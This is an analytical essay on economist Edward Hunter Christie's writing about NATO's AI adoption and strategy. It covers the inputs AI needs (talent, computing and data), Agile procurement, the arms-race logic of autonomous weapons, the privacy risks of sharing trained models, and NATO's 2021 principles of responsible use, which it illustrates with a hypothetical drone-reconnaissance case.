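# Edward Hunter Christie on NATO's artificial intelligence strategy and defense innovation

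## 2014 to 2020: a NATO economist turns to artificial intelligence

Edward Hunter Christie is an economist who worked at NATO from 2014 to 2020 and was lead consultant for its first artificial intelligence (AI) strategy in 2021. His writing on AI starts from adoption, which means bringing a technology into regular use in armed forces and defense ministries, as distinct from inventing it. He treats adoption as an economic problem, asking what a military organization has to hire, buy and collect before AI becomes useful to it, and how far a surplus of one of these inputs can make up for a shortage of another.

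### Career and the White Papers

Christie researched trade, investment and the security of energy supply at the Vienna Institute for International Economic Studies from 2002 to 2010, according to a staff profile from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, *Edward Hunter Christie*. In a study finished shortly afterwards, *Vulnerability and Bargaining Power in EU-Russia Gas Relations*, Christie, Baev and Golovko (2011) examined the two weeks of January 2009 when Russian gas stopped flowing through Ukraine. Bulgaria lost about 66 percent of its supply and its industrial production fell by 10.6 percent that month, while most EU members had no measurable shortage. The study also modeled joint gas purchases by European companies. In the model, buying jointly could lower the group's average price, but not necessarily the price for every member, and some importers could lose profits by joining.

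From 2010 to 2014 Christie worked for a European industry association, first as senior economic adviser and then as chief economist. The College of Europe's *Edward Hunter Christie* identifies the association as the Community of European Railway and Infrastructure Companies. He was then NATO's defense economist until 2019. Encompass' author page, *Edward Hunter Christie*, describes the job as writing assessments and briefings on defense economics for the Secretary General's office and the member states' delegations.

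Christie wrote mainly about defense spending in those years. In *The Demand for Military Expenditure in Europe*, Christie (2019) built an indicator of "fiscal capacity", the room a government has for short-term spending choices. The indicator explained changes in European defense spending between 2007 and 2016 better than growth forecasts did. In a November 2017 blog post, *Do European Allies have the economic and fiscal capacity to fulfill their NATO commitments?*, Christie concluded that most European members had growing room to meet their spending goals, and named Italy, Portugal, Belgium and Spain as the hard cases because they combined high debt with low defense budgets.

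Christie then moved to innovation policy as deputy head of the NATO Innovation Unit, a headquarters staff unit that designed policies and programs to speed the adoption of new technology. The unit dates from 2019, though Soare (2021), in *Innovation as Adaptation*, gives 2020. There Christie drafted two White Papers, one on AI and one on autonomous systems. A white paper sets out a problem and the policy options before officials make a decision. The two were part of a larger set, as Soare records that NATO's Innovation Board had presented white papers on all the priority technologies since 2020. According to NATO (2020), the Board brings together the organization's senior leaders to coordinate innovation work and find out what is blocking it.

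NATO has not published the two papers, and the Finnish Institute of International Affairs calls them internal, so their recommendations are unknown outside the alliance. The evidence for Christie's part in them comes from biographies on the websites of institutions that hosted him. The Aspen Institute Central Europe's *Edward Hunter Christie* (2021) describes him as "lead author" of both papers, which implies that others contributed. The Martens Centre's *Edward Hunter Christie* describes him as "the author" of the one on AI. Credit for the wider program also overlaps, as the Atlantic Council's *Rob Murray* credits Murray, NATO's first head of innovation, with leading the development of the alliance's principles for AI. These accounts are compatible, since several people usually work on a staff paper in an international organization, but they don't show who contributed which idea.

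### An alliance without an agreed AI policy

A staff paper does not bind the Allies, as NATO calls its member states. They consult, without voting, until they reach a decision that all of them accept. This rule applies at every level, from the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, down to the subordinate committees (NATO, 2023). The founding treaty does not mention the rule, as Traugutt (2016) points out in *Is Consensus Still Necessary Within NATO?*, but the alliance has followed it since 1949. In 2020 NATO had thirty members, any of which could hold up a common text on AI.

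In 2020, just after leaving the post of NATO legal adviser, Hill wrote in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* that the alliance had no agreed policy on military AI and that discussions were at an early stage. Hill explained that governments were already discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva and did not want to repeat the debate in Brussels. They were also reluctant to accept rules that might slow innovation or put those who obeyed them at a disadvantage. France, Germany and the United States had published national strategies or principles with similar vocabulary, but it was unclear whether they would apply the words in the same way to a particular military system. AI was also hard to reconcile with consensus decision-making, because a system that speeds up military action could look like a way around the Council's political control. Hill thought the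 underlying problem might be trust.

### Three kinds of military AI

In November 2020 NATO published Christie's article on AI in its magazine *NATO Review*. The article is the nearest public counterpart to the unpublished White Paper, though it describes work in progress and sets no policy. It explains what AI is, classifies its military uses, discusses adoption in economic terms, and ends with a passage on responsible use.

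The article defines AI as the "ability of machines to perform tasks that typically require human intelligence", such as recognizing patterns, making predictions or taking action. For this definition, Christie cites *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040*, a report by NATO's own scientists, Reding and Eaton, which carries a notice that it is not the official position of NATO or its governments. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon, objected that definitions of this type are easy to write but have no practical use, because they do not help a ministry decide which of its projects and staff count as AI. Christie borrowed the article's main classification from the same study. The objection matters less here because the article soon narrows its subject to machine learning, which means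 building software by fitting statistical models to data instead of writing every rule by hand.

The classification divides military AI into three types, based on how much the user controls the environment and how serious a failure would be. Enterprise AI runs in tightly controlled settings where a failure endangers nobody, such as software for personnel or financial management. Operational AI is used on missions, for instance to control an unmanned vehicle, and an opponent shapes the environment and a failure may kill. Mission support AI falls between the two and includes logistics, maintenance and intelligence work. The RAND study's example is Project Maven, an American program that uses machine learning to help analysts go through drone video. The drones film over a war zone, but the video is processed in the United States.

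Tarraf and colleagues had used four factors, and Christie's summary keeps two. It omits tempo, meaning how fast the system must produce an answer, and resources, meaning the data, computing power and communications it can count on. The simplification is defensible because the RAND team observed that the four factors tend to vary together, but they don't always. An intelligence tool may mislabel a vehicle in a calm office, and the error may still lead to a strike on the wrong target. Such a case doesn't fit neatly into one of the RAND team's categories, which the team warned have no neat boundaries. Leaving out resources is also a little odd in an article about adoption, since scarce data is a large part of what makes operational AI difficult. In the RAND study's comparison, software that recognizes cats in web pictures from a desk in the Pentagon may need quite different techniques from software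 that recognizes missile launchers in satellite images during a battle.

Christie suggested that the categories could help set priorities. The RAND team had roughly estimated when each would be deployed at scale, counting from 2019: within five years for enterprise AI, five to ten years for most mission support AI, and more than ten years for most operational AI. The last estimate now looks too long for at least one kind of weapon. In *From Data to Victory*, an article in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Goldman and Grossman (2026) describe Ukrainian attack drones whose software locks onto a patch of the camera image and steers to the target even if Russian jamming cuts the operator's radio link. An American and a Ukrainian company partnered to mass-produce them. However, expensive weapons have had this kind of tracking since the 1970s, so the drones are better evidence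 that the technology has become cheaper than that machines can cope with new situations. The RAND estimate also allowed for exceptions, since it covered only most operational AI.

### Talent, computing and data

Economists usually model output as a function of two production factors, labor and capital, together with material inputs. Christie applies this model to AI, with specialist talent as labor, computing and storage infrastructure as capital, and data as the key material input.

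Christie answers "essentially no" to the question of whether data is like oil, a comparison that was common at the time and that this arrangement suggests. He grants that data, like oil, must be extracted and refined before use, but he sees two differences. The supply of data grows as output grows, whereas burning oil uses it up. Data is also "specific, not fungible". One barrel of crude can replace another of the same grade, but each use of data needs records or simulations of exactly the situation in question. A million photographs of ships, for example, will not help a model predict when a helicopter gearbox will fail.

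Christie's earlier work on gas shows the value of fungibility, although the article does not draw the comparison. Christie and colleagues found that when Russian deliveries stopped in 2009, countries coped mainly by emptying storage and piping gas to one another, while extra shipments of liquefied gas covered 24 percent of the import gap. These measures worked because gas from one source can replace gas from another. A defense ministry without gearbox records can turn only to a country that flies the same helicopter and is willing to share. Hill, who did use the fuel metaphor, was worried about this kind of sharing because there was no agreed transatlantic approach to the law on who owns data and on what terms others may use it. The question is more pressing if data is specific, since an Ally that is refused one dataset cannot simply buy another.

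The article therefore advises defense ministries to first digitize more of their work and to adopt data policies that cover collection, access, storage, documentation, cleaning and legal compliance. *Messier than Oil*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, makes a similar argument. It examines whether China's large stock of data gives it a military lead over the United States, and concludes that the advantage in a given application belongs to the country that first has data for it cleaned, labeled and ready for training, not the one with the most raw data. Commercial data also transfers poorly to operational military systems.

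Christie also argues that talent, computing and data are far more complements than substitutes in AI. In his view, more of one can sometimes make up for less of another, but each is generally of little use without the others, so an organization needs to invest substantially in all three.

As an illustration that is not Christie's and uses invented numbers, suppose a ministry wants models that predict breakdowns, one for each type of vehicle. It has enough specialists for ten models, enough computing power for ten, and enough usable maintenance records for three. If the inputs are strict complements, so that none can make up for a shortage of another, output is the smallest of the three numbers, min(10, 10, 3) = 3. If plentiful inputs can cover part of a shortage, for instance when good engineers get more out of limited records, the harmonic mean can represent output, which is then 3 ÷ (1/10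 + 1/10 + 1/3) ≈ 5.6. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, output is the plain average, about 7.7.

| | Strict complements | Looser complements | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (10, 10, 3) | 3.0 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Computing power doubled (10, 20, 3) | 3.0 | 6.2 | 11.0 |
| Usable data doubled (10, 10, 6) | 6.0 | 8.2 | 8.7 |

An official who believed the figures in the right-hand column would buy more servers. Under either kind of complementarity, doubling the computing power adds nothing or about a tenth, so the money should go into records. Christie's article has no measurements showing which column describes real defense ministries, but there was some evidence that data was a constraint at the Pentagon. Tarraf and colleagues reported in 2019 that it often lacked the data it needed, and that people had trouble tracing, understanding and accessing the data it did have,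 or combining it across systems.

### The data claim after general-purpose models

When Christie wrote, developers usually built a military application by training a model on labeled examples of its task. Developers of large language models instead train one model on an enormous collection of text, a stage known as pretraining, and then adapt, or fine-tune, it for particular jobs. One body of data thus serves many uses, which is close to what Christie said data could not do. Goldman, a strategist at the US National Security Agency, and Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, write that pretraining requires very large computing facilities, while fine-tuning on a selected task needs far more modest resources.

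The 2020 article's warning that machine learning performs poorly with small datasets is too strong for pretrained models. A ministry that uses such a model can also benefit from computing power and data that someone else has paid for, which loosens the link between its own three budgets.

The claim that military data is specific has held up better. Goldman and Grossman write that many language models still lack good data, and they call the shortage of it in warfighting a "fundamental limitation". They contrast this with computer code, where models became strong because examples are plentiful online and answers are fairly easy to check. Very little of that is true of combat. They add that better data can replace more data, so small specialized models often match the largest ones. Such models, they note, found some of the same software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos did in the spring of 2026.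 Data is abundant in software, however, so this example cannot show that a small model would do as well on sonar recordings. Goldman and Grossman argue the general point about warfare but do not measure it.

Christie's claim still holds in a narrower form. A ministry no longer needs a large, purpose-made dataset to begin, but it still needs specific data to adapt a general model to its own equipment and opponents. It also needs more of that data to test whether the adapted model works, because a good score on public text does not predict performance on radar data.

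Complementarity holds up better, at least for those who pretrain models. Goldman and Grossman cite scaling laws, which relate a language model's size to its performance. Under these laws, a bigger model performs better only if there is enough data and computing power to match. For the armies that use such models, their list of common causes of failure goes beyond Christie's three ingredients. It includes poor data and missing infrastructure, but also models that never leave the laboratory and users with too little training. They write that in military organizations, separate units are likely to build the infrastructure, develop the models and put them into operation, with little contact between them.

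## 2021: the obstacles to adopting AI in an alliance

In "The NATO Alliance and the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Adoption", Christie discusses many organizational problems, including poor contact between the military units that build AI and the units that use it. Lucarelli, Marrone and Moro (2021) published the chapter in *NATO Decision-Making in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* after an online conference in November 2020. Allied Command Transformation, the NATO headquarters that prepares the alliance's forces for the future, helped organize the conference.

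Christie observes that most analysts start from a future in which armed forces already have AI. They ask whether machines will leave less time for tactical decisions, whether Allies with different levels of technology can still fight together, and what rules should limit autonomous weapons. Christie considers these questions valid, but thinks getting to that future may be "far more challenging, complex, and disruptive" than the future itself suggests, because AI changes an organization that is still adopting it. He names four obstacles: the way ministries develop software, the shortage of specialists, access to data, and dealings with civilian technology companies. The last of these matters most for the funding programs he wrote about later.

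Christie also suggests that policy work on regulating future autonomous systems, though important and difficult, is conceptually simpler than adopting AI. That work leaves open how armed forces will develop the technology and fit it into their equipment and chains of command. The comparison is plausible, because governments can agree on a text about autonomous weapons without changing how their ministries hire or buy, while adoption requires such changes in every member state. Most participants in the conference's working group on AI also expected adoption to be difficult, according to the summary by Andrea Gilli of the NATO Defense College. Some wanted extensive reforms, while others warned that quick ones could backfire, and recalled that an earlier debate about a "revolution in military affairs" had led to some questionable policy choices.

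Christie addressed the question more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence and Western Defence Policy*, a Martens Centre conceptual note from January 2021. He described AI as a general-purpose technology and asked how countries in NATO, the European Union or both could make the most of it, bearing in mind its possible uses in defense.

### The arms race and human supervision

The chapter briefly discusses autonomous weapons, arguing from first principles. If governments expect AI to one day handle most tactical military activity without human involvement, each major power will fear that its rivals will soon make tactical decisions much faster than its own forces can. Because people slow these decisions down, each power has a reason to remove people from the process before an opponent does. This leads to a race to use autonomous systems ever more widely.

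Game theorists would call this a prisoner's dilemma, though Christie does not use the term. If two powers both keep a person in every firing decision, neither is faster. If only one removes the person, its weapons shoot first. Each power therefore does better by removing the person, whatever the other does. But if both do, they are again equally fast and have less control over their weapons.

Countries that would lose such a race have an incentive to prevent it. Christie expects states with less capacity to build autonomous weapons to call for international limits, and leading powers to prefer looser rules. Governments had taken roughly these positions in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, so he concludes that they had already accepted something like the initial assumption. This inference is weaker than the rest of the argument. A government without an advanced arms industry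 may want a ban for humanitarian reasons, and one that exports weapons may oppose it for commercial reasons, even if neither has thought much about the speed of decisions. The race may also be slower than the argument implies, because rivals have trouble adopting AI too. The working group's experts thought that China, like NATO's members, would have to trade off control against innovation.

Despite the pressure of the race, Christie expected people to keep supervising machines, even at the tactical level. International norms would contribute, but the main reason was that combat is complex and unpredictable. Unmanned systems might not cope alone with everything they could meet, so commanders would be unwilling to entrust certain tasks to them. Christie accepted that full autonomy looked attractive for narrowly defined uses. Otherwise, he expected the priority to be human-machine teaming, which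 means dividing work between people and machines so that they are effective together. Armed forces would also have to get machines to cooperate with one another and design systems in which many people and many kinds of machine could operate at once. All of this would require common standards and extensive testing.

For several years the war in Ukraine bore out this expectation. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, told Nover that full autonomy was far from deployment at the front, where drones automated only separate functions such as navigation (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarizes a CSIS report which found that Ukrainian operators made the attack decisions and could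 override autonomous functions at any time. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) describes an exception. A drone maker told the magazine *New Scientist* that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in a test, but that the test never led to wider use.

Autonomy has gone further in some narrow uses, such as air defense. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each shot. When many drones attack at once, waiting for approval can lead to more deaths than letting the system fire under rules people set in advance. The software's task is also simpler than it would be on the ground, where soldiers, civilians and buildings are close together.

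A Russian attack on July 6, 2026, is harder to reconcile with Christie's view. A drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes an investigation by *The New York Times*. Ukrainian officials and experts who examined wreckage from the attacks on the city believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the gas station and that software then chose the final target. It was one of about six drones flying together, which had cameras but no antennas and transmitted no radio signals. Each contained a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the software could recognize propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached them.

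The machine could not cope with its surroundings, as Christie had feared, and the Russians launched it anyway. His argument works best for commanders who would face consequences for a mistake. A commander who has plenty of cheap drones and cares little about civilian deaths can accept many failures. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely, and Christie's arms-race argument leads to the same outcome. That had not happened by the fall of 2026. Meduza describes both armies as still experimenting, and Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* reports Ukrainian military officials saying that people still decide whether to use lethal force. Christie's expectation still fits most of the weapons in use, but it depends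 on the commander's tolerance for error and the machine's limits.

### Waterfall and Agile development

Defense ministries usually buy major equipment using what software engineers call the Waterfall model, in which a project completes each step before starting the next. Software companies now mostly prefer Agile development, in which they build a rough version quickly, give it to users, and revise it repeatedly.

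Suppose a navy wants software to find mines in sonar images. Under Waterfall, officers spend the first year writing requirements, including that the software must recognize eight known types of mine. A company wins the contract in the second year, writes the software in the third and submits it for testing in the fourth. Ships receive it in the fifth. If an opponent lays a ninth type of mine in the third year, the company must still deliver what the contract specifies unless the navy reopens the requirements.

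Under Agile, the navy starts from the general problem that its operators cannot get through all their sonar images. Six weeks later, one ship tries a crude version of the software that mistakes lobster pots for mines. The operators report this, the developers add labeled images of lobster pots to the training data, and the ship gets a better version two weeks later. When the ninth type of mine appears, the developers include it in the next update.

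This way of working makes procurement difficult. The navy cannot describe the final product in a contract because nobody knows what it will be, and approval procedures favor predictable projects. Developers need to talk to the sonar operators and see their recordings, so contractors must have security clearances and easy access to the navy's premises and systems. Money, computing power and test facilities have to be available at short notice. Security checks and data preparation have to continue throughout the project. The industry calls these practices DevSecOps, which combines development, security and operations in one process, and DataOps, which automates the supply and checking of data.

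Christie acknowledges that the slow method has advantages, because stable requirements and long timetables leave time to test equipment thoroughly and to learn from exercises. A navy can correct faulty software in two weeks, but it cannot correct a faulty hull that quickly. He therefore leaves open how far Agile should extend to physical equipment, budgeting, procurement and personnel management. He advises experimenting and revising, with support from senior officials.

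In 2021 NATO's communications agency and the innovation hub at Allied Command Transformation already worked this way, but the concepts were "unfamiliar or unknown" in many other parts of the organization. One participant in the working group pointed to a related difficulty in NATO's structure. Allied Command Operations runs current missions and Allied Command Transformation prepares for future ones, and member governments give current missions priority. Agile needs users and developers to work side by side, but NATO puts many of them in separate commands. Allied Command Transformation calls for Agile across NATO's own organization in a text on the NATO Defense College website, and describes a partnership with the communications agency to introduce DevSecOps on a large scale. The text shows that the command shares Christie's diagnosis, but it describes plans and reports no results.

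Christie (2022), in *Defence cooperation in artificial intelligence*, argues that the speed of Agile development can also harm interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces and systems to exchange services and work together. Large military platforms take years to develop, so Allies have time to agree on standards or decide to buy the same model. A small software team may finish in weeks or months, which leaves Allies less time to coordinate.

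Suppose a second navy develops its own mine-finding software, which sorts objects by how dangerous they look, while the first navy's software sorts them by type. On a joint operation, neither navy could put the other's results straight onto its own charts. The two could have agreed on categories beforehand, but if every such choice went through NATO's committees, the teams would lose the speed that made Agile attractive. Adapting one navy's software for the other later is also difficult, because their sonars and home waters differ. Christie regards this as a classic but not insurmountable trade-off between inventiveness and common standards. He adds that defense institutions typically have many excellent prototypes but struggle to extend them to a whole ministry, let alone to the alliance.

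One partial solution is to standardize only what passes between systems, such as categories and file formats, and let each team change the rest. Lucarelli and colleagues raise the possibility that NATO could provide cloud computing to its members, as it already provides airspace management. Shared infrastructure would make incompatible choices less likely, but the Allies would first have to agree to pay for it and keep their data on it.

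### Three groups of people

Christie points out that a ministry adopting AI must begin by recruiting large numbers of technical experts in fields such as computer science, mathematics and robotics, and it must then keep them. It also has to retrain some of its project managers, intelligence analysts, logistics managers and legal advisers so that they can use AI, support its introduction and sort out problems. Finally, it has to educate its senior decision-makers, because they will be responsible for AI and data, and AI may affect their ordinary military and political decisions too. In the mine-hunting example, the three groups would include the engineers who write the software, the sonar analysts and lawyers who work with it, and the admiral who decides whether to send ships through a strait that the software has marked as clear.

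Retraining and education can start cheaply. British and American defense bodies had already published introductions to AI for non-technical readers, and the US Congress had told the Pentagon to draw up a strategy for teaching service members about AI. Recruiting experts takes more money and new personnel rules. Christie describes hiring in typical defense institutions as slow, with inflexible terms on tenure and salary. Staff also struggle to move between departments, or between a ministry and a university, a company or another Ally's defense institutions.

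Christie does not estimate how many experts an Ally needs or what they would cost, so the chapter cannot show whether better rules would be enough to compete with private employers. Technology may also reduce the training some jobs require. According to The Decoder, Ukrainian forces can now teach a much wider pool of operators to do tasks that once required many flight hours. This helps the people who use AI, but people are still needed to build and test the software.

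### Privacy law and shared data

Specialists achieve little without data, as Christie had argued in 2020. Armed forces now have so many sensors that they collect more data than they can process, and the American and British defense ministries had both declared data a "strategic asset". Sharing it with other Allies also raises legal difficulties. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which governs the use of personal information, does not apply to defense and security, but some Allies in the EU have extended part or all of it to defense through national law. As a result, two neighboring countries may have different rules for the same kind of record, such as drone video that shows recognizable faces.

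Christie suggests two ways around this patchwork. Governments could make a political commitment to specific goals for sharing data, and each would then choose how to adjust its own national rules. The commitment would not itself change any law, however, and a parliament may refuse to do so. Governments could also use technology that lets partners benefit from data without exposing private details, as an American expert commission on AI had recommended. Christie does not specify the technology. One existing method adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the finished model, though this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

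Both ideas address privacy, which is only part of the problem. Navies withhold sonar recordings because the recordings are secret, even though they contain little or no personal information.

### Sharing models instead of data

Christie further proposes that allies exchange trained models instead of data, an idea he credits to Mark Shiffer, an engineer at the American company Redhorse. This could in principle help with secrecy too. One navy would train the mine-finding software on its own recordings and pass it to a second navy, which would train it further on its own recordings and send it back. Both navies would benefit from all the recordings without sharing them.

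The proposal rests on Christie's claim that if a training set contains more than one record, nobody can deduce its contents by comparing the model before and after training. This seems reasonable for a single number in the model. If training raises it by 10, two records may have contributed 4 and 6, or 3 and 7, and the total does not show which. But a modern model contains millions or billions of numbers, and each one narrows the possibilities.

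Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tested a situation much like the one Christie describes. They compared a language model before and after fine-tuning, and used the difference to select public documents that would change the first version in a similar way. One fine-tuned model sorted news articles into four subjects with 88 percent accuracy. A new model trained on the selected documents, none of which came from the original training data, reached 80 percent, compared with about 65 percent for a model trained on randomly selected documents. The method did less well on a task with fourteen categories, reaching 60 percent compared with the fine-tuned model's 88.

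Morris and colleagues found effective substitutes and did not reconstruct the original documents, so their result does not refute Christie's claim as he worded it. But it does mean that the difference between two versions of a model can contain a lot of information about the data. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison to estimate what share of a training set belongs to each category. With BERT, an older language model, its best estimates were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for assuming that all categories were equally common. With GPT-2 the error was about 10 points. A navy may not mind a partner learning what share of its training data is lobster pots, but it probably would not want the partner to know which types of mine it has studied most.

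These methods require some knowledge of what the hidden data looks like. Morris and colleagues searched public text, and Huang and colleagues assume access to labeled samples from the same source as the training data. Outsiders rarely have such samples of secret recordings. An Ally with the same ships and sonars might have them, and that Ally is also the most likely partner for sharing models.

A theoretical result partly supports Christie. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) studied methods for reconstructing the training records themselves. They proved that without prior knowledge of the data there are infinitely many alternative solutions, which may be arbitrarily far from the real training set. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) agrees that these methods are not guaranteed to find the true records, but notes that researchers have recovered a large fraction of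 them in practice, and that models trained on fewer samples are more vulnerable. This is a particular concern for armed forces, whose datasets for a given task are often small.

Christie's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule. Before sharing a model, an Ally would have to test what the recipient could learn from it, and might need to guard the model almost as closely as the data. Christie did say that the exchange would need "very tightly managed procedures", and that data is easier to clean and document consistently with full access to it. He asked only that Allies include model sharing in their discussions about data, and the later research does not rule that out.

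## October 2021: the NATO strategy and its principles of responsible use

In the second half of the article that NATO published in November 2020, Christie wrote that there was a good case for treating work on adopting military AI and work on rules for its use as "complementary and synergistic", because certain principles support both good engineering and responsible behavior by governments.

### From principle to design requirement

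Christie's example is governability, a principle that some governments had already adopted. A ministry that accepts it needs systems that let people detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that can be disengaged or deactivated if they behave in unintended ways. Engineers have to build and test these abilities, which shows them what the principle left vague. Officials can then write a more detailed version. Christie expected much of this to happen through testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks that a system meets its specification and works for its intended purpose. He also thought NATO's experience with technical standards would help keep the results compatible across the alliance.

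The argument is most convincing for principles that require systems to work reliably. Commanders have little use for software that is untested or that nobody can switch off, so spending on testing and off switches also gives the armed forces something they want. The argument is less convincing when a principle slows the armed forces down, as a rule that kept people in firing decisions would in the arms race Christie described. The 2020 article does not discuss this conflict, though it claims only that "certain essential principles" serve both purposes.

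### What the ministers agreed

NATO's defense ministers agreed on the alliance's first AI strategy on October 21, 2021, and NATO published a summary. The summary lists four aims, which are to set an example in developing and using military AI responsibly, to speed up adoption and improve interoperability, to protect the Allies' AI technology and ability to innovate, and to guard against malicious use of AI by states and others. Under the strategy, NATO will use AI at the "enterprise, mission support and operational levels", the categories that Christie had suggested for setting priorities. However, the strategy applies every principle to every type of AI, and NATO separately promises risk or impact assessments before it deploys a system.

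On October 25 *NATO Review* published an article about the strategy by Christie and Zoe Stanley-Lockman, which the NATO Library lists as *An Artificial Intelligence Strategy for NATO*. Citing it the following year, Christie wrote that NATO had responded to the attention governments and civil society were giving to ethical AI by seeking a consensus on some essential principles, which built on "emerging national commitments". *NATO and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a chapter by Christie and Ertan in a Routledge handbook, similarly discusses NATO as a facilitator that helps its members find common approaches to adopting AI and to meeting the demand for principles of responsible state behavior.

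NATO had few national commitments to build on. Two months before the strategy, Stanley-Lockman (2021) found in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* that the United States was the only country to have formally adopted ethical principles for AI in defense. France had set out its views in detail, Britain and Canada were still developing theirs, and Germany and the Netherlands had published little. The table matches NATO's six principles with the five that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020.

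| NATO, 2021 | What the Allies commit to | Pentagon, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where it applies | No separate principle |
| Responsibility and accountability | Use appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility | Responsible |
| Explainability and traceability | Make applications appropriately understandable and transparent, and have procedures for reviewing them | Traceable |
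| Reliability | Define each use, and test safety, security and robustness within it throughout the system's life | Reliable |
| Governability | Keep to the intended functions, with suitable human-machine interaction, detection of unintended consequences and a way to shut the system down | Governable |
| Bias mitigation | Take active steps to minimize unintended bias in applications and data | Equitable |

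Reliability and governability are the most specific of the six principles. Reliability requires "explicit, well-defined use cases" and limits testing to those uses, so a good result in one use doesn't show that a system is reliable in another. The testing may follow NATO's certification procedures, national ones or both. Governability covers deployed systems, which may behave in ways their designers did not intend. The wording of the governability principle is close to Christie's in 2020, but he was describing national principles, so the similarity doesn't show that he wrote NATO's version.

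Three of the principles depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", which the summary does not define. The summary calls the principles a baseline for more detailed practices to follow.

### A drone that recognizes vehicles

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) discusses NATO's principles alongside three systems that help people make decisions. A hypothetical case of this kind shows what reliability and governability would require. An Ally buys software that finds armored vehicles in surveillance drone video and marks each one on a screen. An analyst then decides whether to send the vehicle's position to the artillery.

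The Ally first has to define the use. "Finding enemy vehicles" is too broad, because no set of tests could cover every place, season and type of vehicle. Engineers could test a narrower use, such as finding armored vehicles by day, from a height of one to three kilometers, over farmland in summer. When the brigade moves into a town or the first snow falls, the software is outside its defined use and the old test results no longer apply. The Ally then needs to test it again on images of the new conditions, which it may not have, and a commander under pressure may leave the software on without that test.

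Testing within the defined use can also mislead. Suppose the software marks 95 percent of the armored vehicles in the test videos and wrongly marks 2 percent of the tractors and trucks. If the drone flies over 10 armored vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones on an ordinary day, the software will correctly mark about 9.5 vehicles and wrongly mark 20, so about two out of three marks will be on civilian vehicles. The test figures were accurate, but the definition of the use did not include how rare armored vehicles would be. Engineers who noticed this would add it to the definition, which is the kind of refinement Christie expected. They would also have to repeat the tests after each software update, which could be every two weeks with Agile development.

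To detect unintended behavior, the software could compare new video with its training images and warn the analyst when they differ too much. The crew will learn to ignore the warning if it is too sensitive, but it will miss the change if it is not sensitive enough. An analyst who looks only at the software's marks can notice false ones but not the vehicles it missed, so someone has to check a sample of the video it left unmarked.

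Disengagement is simple while the radio link works, since the analyst can switch off the marking and watch the plain video. If the opponent jams the link, the command can't reach the drone, so the designers have to decide beforehand what it will do, and the principle doesn't specify which choice is right. The drone could stop marking and fly home after ten seconds without a signal, but then the opponent could end any surveillance flight by jamming the link. Some Ukrainian attack drones do the opposite and keep steering to their target after losing the link.

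Now suppose the army connects the software directly to its guns, which fire 20 seconds after a mark appears unless the analyst cancels. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) would call this "on-the-loop" control, in which people can only abort an action, whereas the earlier arrangement, in which the analyst made the decision, was "in-the-loop". An analyst who needs 15 seconds to check each mark can handle one, but if four appear together, the guns will fire at three of them before anyone has checked them. The Ally could still claim that the system meets the governability principle because the cancel button works.

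### Principles without thresholds

The drone case supports the criticism in CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* that each of the six principles needs detailed guidance from NATO. Writing this guidance is difficult because members differ in their ethical views, threat assessments and infrastructure. NATO also has no mechanism for enforcing AI standards.

Stanley-Lockman had warned that such differences could damage a coalition. Allies that fielded their systems under different legal authorizations and rules of engagement might be unable to operate together. If one country set a higher threshold for what it would contribute, others might feel that it was not taking an equal share of the risk to life. But Stanley-Lockman found more agreement than disagreement among the countries studied, all of which accepted that existing law applied and that people must remain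 responsible for decisions. Stanley-Lockman deliberately left autonomous weapons out of the study.

*The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) compares German and American policy on lethal autonomous weapons. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejects those that operate entirely outside human control. American policy permits them subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that official guidance describes as deliberately flexible. NATO's principles call for both countries to keep their systems accountable and governable, but do not specify whose rule applies when the two use a shared network to find and attack a target. It is also unsettled whether responsibility for a strike would lie with the country that fired, the one whose sensors found the target, or the commander whose network settings determined when to fire. Oktenli does not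 consider this a crisis yet, but expects the danger to grow as shared networks become faster.

Oktenli proposes that each country declare its threshold in machine-readable form. A shared system would apply the strictest one, record which it had used, and rehearse disagreements in exercises. This would resolve the conflict in the drone case, since the guns would wait for approval if any participant required it. However, everyone could act only as fast as the most cautious member allowed, and governments may not want to reveal in advance exactly when they would allow their forces to fire.

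NATO answers the charge of vagueness by saying that other bodies will supply the detail. In the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*, Nikos Loutas, who heads NATO's data and AI policy, says a review board exists to ensure the principles are not just theoretical. Another defense is that NATO decides by consensus. Hill had found governments wary of new rules, and they would probably have rejected a text with numerical thresholds. The drawback of the agreed wording was that each Ally could interpret "appropriate" in its own way.

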